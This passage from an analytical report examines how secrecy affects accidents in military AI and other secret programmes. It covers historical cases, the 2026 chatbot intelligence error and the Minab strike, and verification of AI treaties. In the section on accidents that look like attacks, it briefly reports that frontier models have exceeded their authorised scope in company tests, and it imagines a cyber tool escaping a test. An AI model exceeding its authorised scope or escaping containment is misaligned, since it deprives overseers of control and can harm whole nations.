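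But the figures in the paper also weaken this reading. The United States had 40 missiles when it discovered the truth and over 1,000 by 1965, so more than nine-tenths of the build-up came after that discovery. It may have ordered some of those missiles earlier, and big programmes are slow to stop. Even so, removing the secrecy did not end the race, and the Americans competed no less once they knew they were far ahead of a bitter enemy.

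The missile gap is good evidence that hiding and bluffing can make a rival arm faster, but only indirect evidence that they make its weapons less safe, since a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky, but they do not identify any test skipped or precaution dropped because of the mistaken estimates.

### The case for secrecy

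Governments have serious reasons to hide their capabilities, one of which is that a public success can start a race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. He then sped it up, and after a failed attempt in December the United States reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these examples to show that hiding can be safer when competitors are closely matched.

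Sputnik is a convincing example of a demonstration that provoked a rival. South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons are a weaker example of secrecy preventing a race, because the superpowers already had thousands of warheads and would hardly have raced over a handful of South African ones. Secrecy mainly helped South Africa avoid isolation or retaliation, and this sort of secrecy works only until somebody finds out.

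Secrecy can also slow the spread of dangerous techniques. Biologists have published the gene sequences of Ebola and other deadly pathogens online, where terrorists can read them. Spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two, so better-kept secrets would have given the Americans more time. Similarly, publishing full details of an AI system that can break into protected networks would help other governments, and some criminals, to copy it.

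The best argument for secrecy justifies hiding methods, but not how often a drone misidentifies its target or whether an officer has to approve each shot. A government could disclose both without releasing any code. But the line is not always clear. Rivals who see that something can be done learn that it is worth trying, and an enemy may learn from an error rate how to fool the drone.

The other main defence of secrecy is that a general who doesn't know how good his enemy's defences are may decide not to attack. Weak states benefit most from this. The Soviet Union had only four missiles in 1961, so it had an obvious reason not to publish the number. But secrecy that helps one state in a dispute may be bad for both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states prefer to hide their capabilities to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely.

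Doubt about a state's capabilities deters a rival only if the rival responds by being careful. The rival may instead arm faster, as the United States did, or drop precautions, like the two states with border drones in the earlier example. Doubt is therefore a particularly poor defence against accidents. States can also deter by showing their strength, as the superpowers did with their hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

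On these arguments, a state should usually guard its methods and be more open about its safety rules and test results. The case for openness about capability is strongest early on, when progress is uncertain and a small lead gives little advantage, but states have less reason to be open as success looks more likely. American physicists began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to promote secrecy too, and to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If they are right, a government that waits until it fears a race before offering to share information will probably find its rival no longer willing to listen.

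## Does secrecy make accidents more likely inside a programme?

Secrecy can cause accidents even when no rival is watching, because it limits who can find a fault, hear about it or make anyone fix it. Old secret programmes offer better evidence of this than military AI does, because many of their records are now public.

### From a hidden fault to an accident

Suppose an army builds software that recommends targets, and the software sometimes mistakes a wedding procession for a military convoy. In an open programme, university researchers, rival companies and foreign customers might notice the fault. In a secret one, only people with the right clearance can look for it. If each reviewer works independently and has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the fault (an invented figure), a group of fifty will miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time and a group of five will miss it 59 per cent of the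 time. Real reviewers share blind spots, so adding people helps less than it does in this example. Five insiders who can read the code may also be more likely to find the fault than fifty outsiders without access to it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that commercial secrecy and military classification together prevent independent scrutiny. It says that only the suppliers know how systems such as Lavender performed in evaluations, and it considers this a conflict of interest.

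Secrecy also keeps people inside a programme from sharing what they know. During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, purified uranium for the atomic bomb, and most of its workers did not know what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited from the bomb laboratory and saw workers wheeling around large containers of uranium solution. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it held less. It did not know that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water. After Segrè's visit, the army let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's engineers, who changed the design.

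Secret AI programmes could repeat this mistake. Two programmes may use the same commercial model, and a team that discovers the wedding fault can't warn another team it has never heard of. Officials can also easily dismiss critics without clearance by telling them they would think differently if they had seen the classified results.

Courts often can't help either. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and nine people died. Three widows sued, but the Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force. A daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance, including missing heat shields on the engines.

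Secrecy may also help prevent accidents, because people admit mistakes more readily when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. American military safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality for this reason, and civil aviation has confidential reporting schemes too. But these schemes conceal who made a mistake so that the lesson can be shared as widely as possible, which classification often prevents.

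### Can a careful organisation avoid accidents?

Sociologists disagree about how far good management can prevent disasters. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argues that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to sort out a mistake. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and a cyber tool that spreads at machine speed probably is too.

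A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They became known as high-reliability theorists. They found that these organisations trained constantly, had backup systems, and let junior staff stop an operation if they saw a danger. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day his commander held a ceremony to praise him.

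The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in the archives, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to favour the optimists. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong bell, the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

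The two schools disagree about alarms and backups like these. High-reliability theorists think backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while Perrow and Sagan point out that every backup also adds a new way to fail. The Berkeley group saw the military's discipline and strong shared culture as aids to safety, but Sagan thought they could also produce excessive loyalty, contempt for outside experts and cover-ups. He listed secrecy among the reasons organisations fail to learn from accidents.

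La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised perfect safety and that the two theories were not really rivals. La Porte also considered knowledgeable outside watchers important to high reliability. So both schools give reasons to expect more accidents in a programme that nobody watches. Their disagreement matters more for deciding how to respond to that risk. On the Berkeley view, a government could make a secret programme safe with great effort and expense. Perrow thought people should give up some technologies, including nuclear weapons.

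### Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of more than a million people. At least 66 people died. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The wind direction pointed to a release on Monday 2 April.

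Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the spores. The meat story misled some good scientists abroad, including Meselson, who found it plausible in the 1980s. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States. He wrote that a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the official log, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. Alibek was not there and was repeating what he had heard. If he was right, the immediate cause was a failure to pass on a message, which could also happen in an open laboratory.

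In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died, almost certainly because the virus had escaped from a laboratory in her building. This laboratory was not secret, and officials identified the disease within days, then traced and vaccinated hundreds of her contacts. Her mother was the only other person to catch it, and she recovered. The government published an inquiry, and laboratories around the world gave up their smallpox stocks until only two still held the virus.

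There is therefore a strong case that secrecy made the leak at Sverdlovsk deadlier, but only a fairly weak case that it caused the leak. Doctors treated the first patients without knowing they should look for anthrax, and antibiotics work best when people take them early. Secrecy may also explain why the army could make anthrax in the middle of a city, since residents couldn't object to a factory they didn't know about. And the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so inviting outside inspectors to check the filters would have risked exposing the programme.

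### The flaw at Chernobyl

The Soviet state withheld much of what its experts knew about the faults in the Chernobyl reactor, although the plant itself was not secret. The reactor's control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. If the operators had pulled nearly all the rods out, pushing them back in first replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, which briefly raised the power there. In some conditions, the shutdown button could therefore increase the reactor's power. When the operators pressed it on 26 April 1986, at the end of a badly run test, the power surge that followed destroyed the reactor.

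Engineers had seen the effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the chief designer had told other plants about it and promised to change the design. He did not change it, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended. The operators' instructions did not explain that keeping enough rods in the core was essential for a safe shutdown. The lessons from a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant did not properly reach the staff at Chernobyl either.

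Chernobyl is stronger evidence than Sverdlovsk that withholding information can cause an accident, because operators who understood the fault would have had a very good reason to stop. But secrecy wasn't the only cause. The designer sent a warning, which people ignored partly because they thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Soviet nuclear regulator was also weak. A strong one could have shut the reactors down until the control rods were fixed, without telling the public anything.

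Secrecy then delayed the right diagnosis. Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators were mainly to blame, and the advisory group's first report largely accepted this. INSAG-7 corrected that report six years later.

### The nuclear navy

The US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers are the best evidence that secrecy need not be dangerous. Their reactor designs are highly classified, but the navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

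Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the US naval reactor programme and led it for more than three decades, gave people who could see its secrets the power to stop the work. His office, Naval Reactors, belonged to both the navy and the civilian agency in charge of atomic energy, so an admiral who wanted a ship quickly could not simply overrule it. It kept its own representatives in shipyards, and examiners from outside the crew regularly tested each ship. Civilian reactor experts with clearances reviewed new designs. Rickover's successors serve eight-year terms, so they outlast most of the people who might press them to hurry.

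The rest of the submarine was less strictly controlled until 10 April 1963, when USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. The court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room. The flooding probably made the reactor shut down, and ice then seems to have blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Before the voyage, the shipyard had tested only 145 of the pipe joints with ultrasound, and found that about 14 per cent of those were below standard.

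The navy responded within months with a programme called SUBSAFE. It now requires records proving that every part that keeps water out was made, installed and tested correctly, and separate auditors can refuse to certify a submarine. Rickover's office also changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster after a shutdown. From 1915 to 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

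The navy made these reforms while keeping most of the inquiry's records secret. It began to release them only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued. NASA, by contrast, worked under constant publicity and still lost two space shuttles. The board that investigated the second loss, in 2003, recommended that NASA learn from the nuclear navy.

The navy is an unusual case, so its record doesn't show that secrecy is harmless. A nuclear programme in the same country did much worse. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, where contractors made plutonium parts for bombs, plutonium caught fire in 1957 and again in 1969. The civilian agency that was supposed to check the contractors was also the one they worked for, and its main concern was producing weapons. In 1989 the FBI raided the plant over environmental crimes. The year before, Congress had created an independent board to examine the safety of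 such plants, with staff cleared to see inside.

Submarines and bomb factories differ in many ways, but both were secret, American and nuclear, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference in their safety records. The more likely explanation is that Rickover's inspectors had real power. Secrecy does harm mainly because it makes weak oversight easier to get away with. Unlike many secret programmes, the navy also had a reason to be careful, because everyone knew its submarines existed and a reactor accident in a foreign harbour would have closed ports to them around the world.

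A secret AI programme could copy much of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, by using cleared inspectors who report to someone other than the programme's head. The United States is instead proposing to cut its testing office. SUBSAFE would be harder to apply to AI, however, because it depends on a certified submarine staying the same until someone records a change, and AI changes much faster than a submarine.

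### The Patriot shootdowns

Military automation killed people on its own side before modern AI. The Patriot is an American system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both men aboard. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

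A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust it. The panel also noted how hard the task was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With that many flights, even a system that rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile will occasionally do so.

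John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, wrote that tests had revealed the misclassification problem earlier. The army had neither fixed it properly nor taught crews enough about it. This resembles Chernobyl, where the experts also knew of a fault that the operators didn't understand. But the Patriot's existence wasn't classified, so an ordinary bureaucracy can mishandle a warning even without secrecy.

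The Patriot used fixed rules, not machine learning, so these deaths are stronger evidence about people's trust in automation than about AI. Such accidents also happen when automation isn't to blame. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to Recently Heard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*, the navy's investigators blamed poor planning and degraded combat systems, and thought tiredness might have contributed.

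### The Chinese ship

A CNN story from 18 September 2026 is a much closer match for the worry about secret military AI. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident that spring, during the American war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Using public information and classified intercepts, the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

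The analyst did not catch the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other, so commanders treated it as accurate. Armed troops were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

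This account rests on anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. Two of the sources described the boarding party, and two said aircraft were airborne. The many other outlets that ran the story were repeating CNN, so they don't corroborate it. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

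CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former official said the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". It is also not public what checks, if any, the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation. The story is probably true in outline, because four people described the operation and the Pentagon had an easy chance to deny it, but the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

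Human analysts made this kind of mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when American intelligence agencies were sure that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and the difference in 2026 was that an armed boarding seems to have been close before anyone had properly checked the evidence.

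An analyst might let such an answer through because people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, a finding by researchers at Wharton, an American business school, that Defense One (2026) reported. Some people rely on the answer even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The research was not about this analyst, who may just have been in a hurry. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI is putting pressure on analysts to work faster, according to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express.

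Secrecy may have made the error harder to catch. Judges have found invented cases in many AI-written court filings since 2023, often because the opposing lawyers looked them up. No opposing lawyer checks an intelligence report, and an analyst can't easily call a shipping company to discuss classified intercepts. Officials inside the system did find the error themselves, but very late. Sources told CNN that there are no common standards across the military for checking information from AI.

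### The school in Minab

Other officials missed a mistake that led two American Tomahawk missiles to strike a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States had meant to hit a military site, so the strike fits the definition of an accident used here, although a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime.

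Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017 walls separated the two, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that the analyst's notes went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility.

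The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence, and it didn't. There is no evidence that the software malfunctioned. Palantir, which makes it, said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and afterwards added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI contributed to this accident because people trusted it to do a job that it wasn't doing.

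Missing oversight explains this accident better than secrecy does. The school was not a secret, and any resident of Minab who had seen the target list could have quickly pointed out the error. But an army has to hide its target list before an attack, so the check had to come from someone with clearance. The Pentagon had teams for this, who study where civilians are and suggest safer ways to strike, but it had cut them back, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, later complained to Hegseth about staff leaving this work across the department.

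Secrecy has mattered more since the strike. In July 2026, senators demanded the full investigation in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been almost complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. If the advisers did choose that date, it is hard to see how the delay protects a military secret. Other users of Maven, including NATO, have to learn from press reports how American officers came to trust it too much.

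### Why the real number is higher

The public record of military AI accidents is short. The ship and the school are the most serious American cases of 2026, and the drone-boat exercise off California in 2025 was milder. The record also includes the strikes in Gaza that relied on faulty AI-generated intelligence. The true number of accidents is almost certainly larger.

Some errors go unnoticed because a strike on the wrong man can look like a success. The military discovers other errors itself and fixes them quietly. The public heard about the ship only because several people talked to CNN months later. One of them said that similar fabrications by AI had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

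The scale of use also makes it unlikely that the known cases are the only ones. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, the Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used its GenAI.mil service within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If there were 20 million prompts and only one in a million led to a dangerous falsehood in an official report, there would still be 20 such reports in five months. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and most prompts probably concern things like travel claims, but the real rate would have to be extremely low for the ship error to be the only case.

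Even senior members of Congress seem unsure how many failures there have been. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked inspectors general to investigate the ship and the school, and to find out whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Reed is one of the eight members whom the Pentagon may brief on its most secret programmes. He may know more than he can put in a public letter, but it would be odd for him to ask for an investigation if he already had the answer.

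A count of reported AI accidents can be too low even if one of the cases in it turns out to be wrong. But an undercount doesn't show that accidents are becoming more common per use of AI, because outsiders don't know how often the military uses it for anything important. The count also can't show that one country is safer than another. China and Russia have hardly any reported AI accidents, but they also have no news outlet like CNN to report them.

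### When an accident looks like an attack

If an accident harms a rival, secrecy makes it much harder for the rival to judge whether the harm was deliberate. Suppose an American cyber tool escapes from a test and shuts down part of China's power grid. Washington says it was a mistake, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack, so Beijing can learn almost nothing from the statement alone. To convince Beijing, Washington would have to reveal how the tool works and what its orders were, which is the information it most wants to hide. Such an escape is plausible, because frontier models have already exceeded their authorised scope in companies' own tests.

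A government that has covered up one accident will find it harder to persuade others that the next one was unintended. After anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet Union insisted for more than a decade that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's automated combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but members of the crew believed it was diving towards them. American officials first said it had been descending and outside its normal route, but the navy's investigation later found that neither was true. Iran's government called the shooting deliberate, and the inaccurate first American account can't have helped persuade it otherwise.

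Sagan describes how an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. It had been circling there to monitor a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether it had been destroyed or only its communications had failed. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion. An explosion close enough to the base would have cut off contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time, just as a Soviet attack would have, so the flight could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

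Beijing could have faced the same problem over the Chinese ship. If American troops had boarded it and someone had died, the Pentagon might have explained that a chatbot had invented the nuclear cargo. That would have been true, but Chinese officials might well have thought it too convenient to believe. The evidence included secret intercepts that the Americans would not have wanted to show them.

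## Can hidden AI projects be detected, and can rivals agree on rules despite secrecy?

Beijing and Washington would depend less on each other's word after an accident if they could already see something of each other's AI programmes. How much they can see depends on what a programme is making. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, all of which leave traces, while developing software that steers a drone leaves almost none.

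### What gives a frontier project away

Researchers often measure the size of these projects in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that running 100,000 of them takes about 130 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure nearer 150. The biggest commercial sites are larger. OpenAI and its partners planned their campus at Abilene, Texas, for about 1,200 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

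Satellites can be used to search for hidden AI data centres without anyone's permission, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

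Joshua Clymer trained software to pick out data centres in satellite images, which produced the closest thing to a published detection rate. The software found all the sites in his sample above 10 megawatts and none of those below. But this is a single analysis, and it did not test sites that a state had deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability of detecting hidden sites. They think a state would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100 chips, but they don't rule it out. They also point out that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

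Chip sales are another clue. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the size of a hidden cluster, but a million chips is ten times the 100,000 in the example above. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had found the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips.

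Electricity records are of limited use in finding hidden AI projects. A data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a foreign government can't simply ask the local utility for its figures. A military site also might not use the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts.

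The people working on a secret AI project may be the hardest part of it to hide. Teague and colleagues considered whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed and found that power and cooling were manageable but repairs were a severe problem, because technicians have to unplug and clean parts by hand. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more probably hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial site. It would still need technicians there, and any of them might reveal the project.

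The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to Moscow. A covert AI project on a similar scale might likewise stay hidden from the public for years while a rival government knew about it. The lack of a public leak is therefore better evidence that journalists don't know of such a project than that Chinese or American spies don't.

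### What leaves almost no trace

Suppose an army wants to adapt a commercial model to recommend targets, and the work takes 100 chips for two weeks (invented figures). If it rents them in a civilian data centre that has 100,000, the job uses a thousandth of the centre's capacity, and the building looks the same from a satellite. The engineers can then carry the finished model out on a portable drive. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accept that remote observation is poor at finding violations that involve only software.

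A treaty could set its limits low enough to catch some of this work. The strictest agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would start monitoring at 16 H100s, the number that the Chinese army laboratory mentioned earlier asked for in May 2025. But inspectors would then have to watch a vast number of ordinary offices and universities, and they would still miss a model running on a drone's own processor.

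The Soviet biological weapons programme survived a treaty ban partly because equipment for growing anthrax also has peaceful uses. Military AI is even easier to disguise. Most of the systems involved in accidents so far, such as targeting tools and chatbots, are hard to detect, but most research on verification is about systems that are easier to detect.

### Counting chips and checking their use

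Many proposals for controlling frontier AI begin with a register of chips. Each country declares its chips and where they are, factories report new ones, and inspectors visit to count them. This is feasible because one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

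A register of data centres shows how much computing power a state has and where, but not what the state uses it for. Generals might accept that more readily than letting an inspector read their files, although an enemy could use the register to choose targets.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how a state could cheat by keeping chips at an undeclared site or in a secret room at a declared one, or by moving them around the building during an inspection. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest remedies borrowed from nuclear inspectors, including tamper-evident cameras and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms. These help at sites the inspectors know about, but the researchers admit that a hidden site with strong security would be hard to find.

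Even a very good chip register can miss many chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a scheme called Plan A for joint American and Chinese control of AI. It aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The other 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. These would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government that collected a third of them could run a large training project.

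Under other proposals, inspectors would check what the chips are doing. In one method, a developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training and declares what it did between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training on a trusted computer and compares the results. If this can be done in a sealed room from which only a yes or no comes out, the inspector learns whether the declaration was true without taking away the model or the data.

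Checking how models were trained would be valuable for enforcing a limit on training frontier models, though some of the technology still needs work. A cheat would train on undeclared chips or keep each job below the limit. These checks would also do little to establish whether a weapon is safe. An inspector could confirm every detail of how an army trained its targeting model without learning that it mistakes weddings for convoys.

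### Inspectors, shared tests and shared knowledge

For that kind of fault, a government's own cleared inspectors would be more useful. The government could give them the power to stop a secret programme, as Rickover's staff could with naval reactors. To keep the programme's methods secret, it could publish only the rules the inspectors apply and perhaps how many systems they rejected. Cheating would be easy, because a government could appoint compliant inspectors or never show them its worst programme, and a rival couldn't tell. But unlike a chip register, this arrangement does some good even if Beijing doesn't believe in it or hasn't heard of it, because inspectors who find the wedding fault still prevent the accident.

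Rivals could also agree on how to test AI systems. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing a method reveals much less than sharing results. A state could publish a test of whether drones can tell buses from lorries in fog without disclosing how its own drones performed.

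There is a nuclear precedent for sharing safety ideas with a rival. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about coded locks on nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of the idea, because America was safer if Soviet bombs had locks too. But a government can agree to shared tests and then skip them, or train a system to pass the known test without making it reliable. Bessent was also talking about models before their release, which may not include anything an army builds for itself.

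*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more ambitious deal between a leader and a laggard in a technology race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power while checking that they don't make bombs.

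If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, it could stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up, and a laggard who foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, and this works without perfect monitoring by either side.

When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything, and a laggard that has almost caught up would presumably rather keep racing. The leader could cheat by withholding its best discoveries, and the laggard by continuing the forbidden work in secret.

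Shared knowledge can also turn out to be more dangerous than the leader intended. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The problem is worse with AI, because it is hard to name a useful AI discovery that wouldn't help an army. The politics also look unfavourable, since Donald Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The safest things to trade would be techniques for preventing accidents, but those may not be valuable enough to persuade a laggard to give up a weapon.

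### Why a verified pause might expire

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that even if the two powers agreed to pause frontier AI and found a way to check compliance, the agreement would get harder to sustain each month, because both sides would keep adding chips. The more chips a side has, the faster it could carry out a breakout, in which it secretly resumes development, and the less time the other side would have to discover this and respond.

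In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power doubles every six months in the example, so a follower that waits a year into the pause before cheating can catch up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years can catch up in 5.7.

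Gan's payoffs can be used to calculate how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, while one that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. If the chance of being caught is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or almost exactly 2.5, so the country has no reason to try. The 32 per cent is the detection rate needed for deterrence in this example, not an estimate of how often anyone would detect a real project.

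As the breakout gets faster, each side must watch more closely to keep the same chance of catching it in time. In the example, adequate monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.8 after two years. Keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so after 18.9 months neither country will pay for adequate monitoring.

If both sides also do the same safety research during the pause and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

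These dates aren't forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the most important payoffs, and the example assumes that even a temporary lead would be a serious victory for the follower. If all that matters is who first builds an AI better than every human expert, the follower's breakout in the main example fails, because the leader restarts on schedule and still wins.

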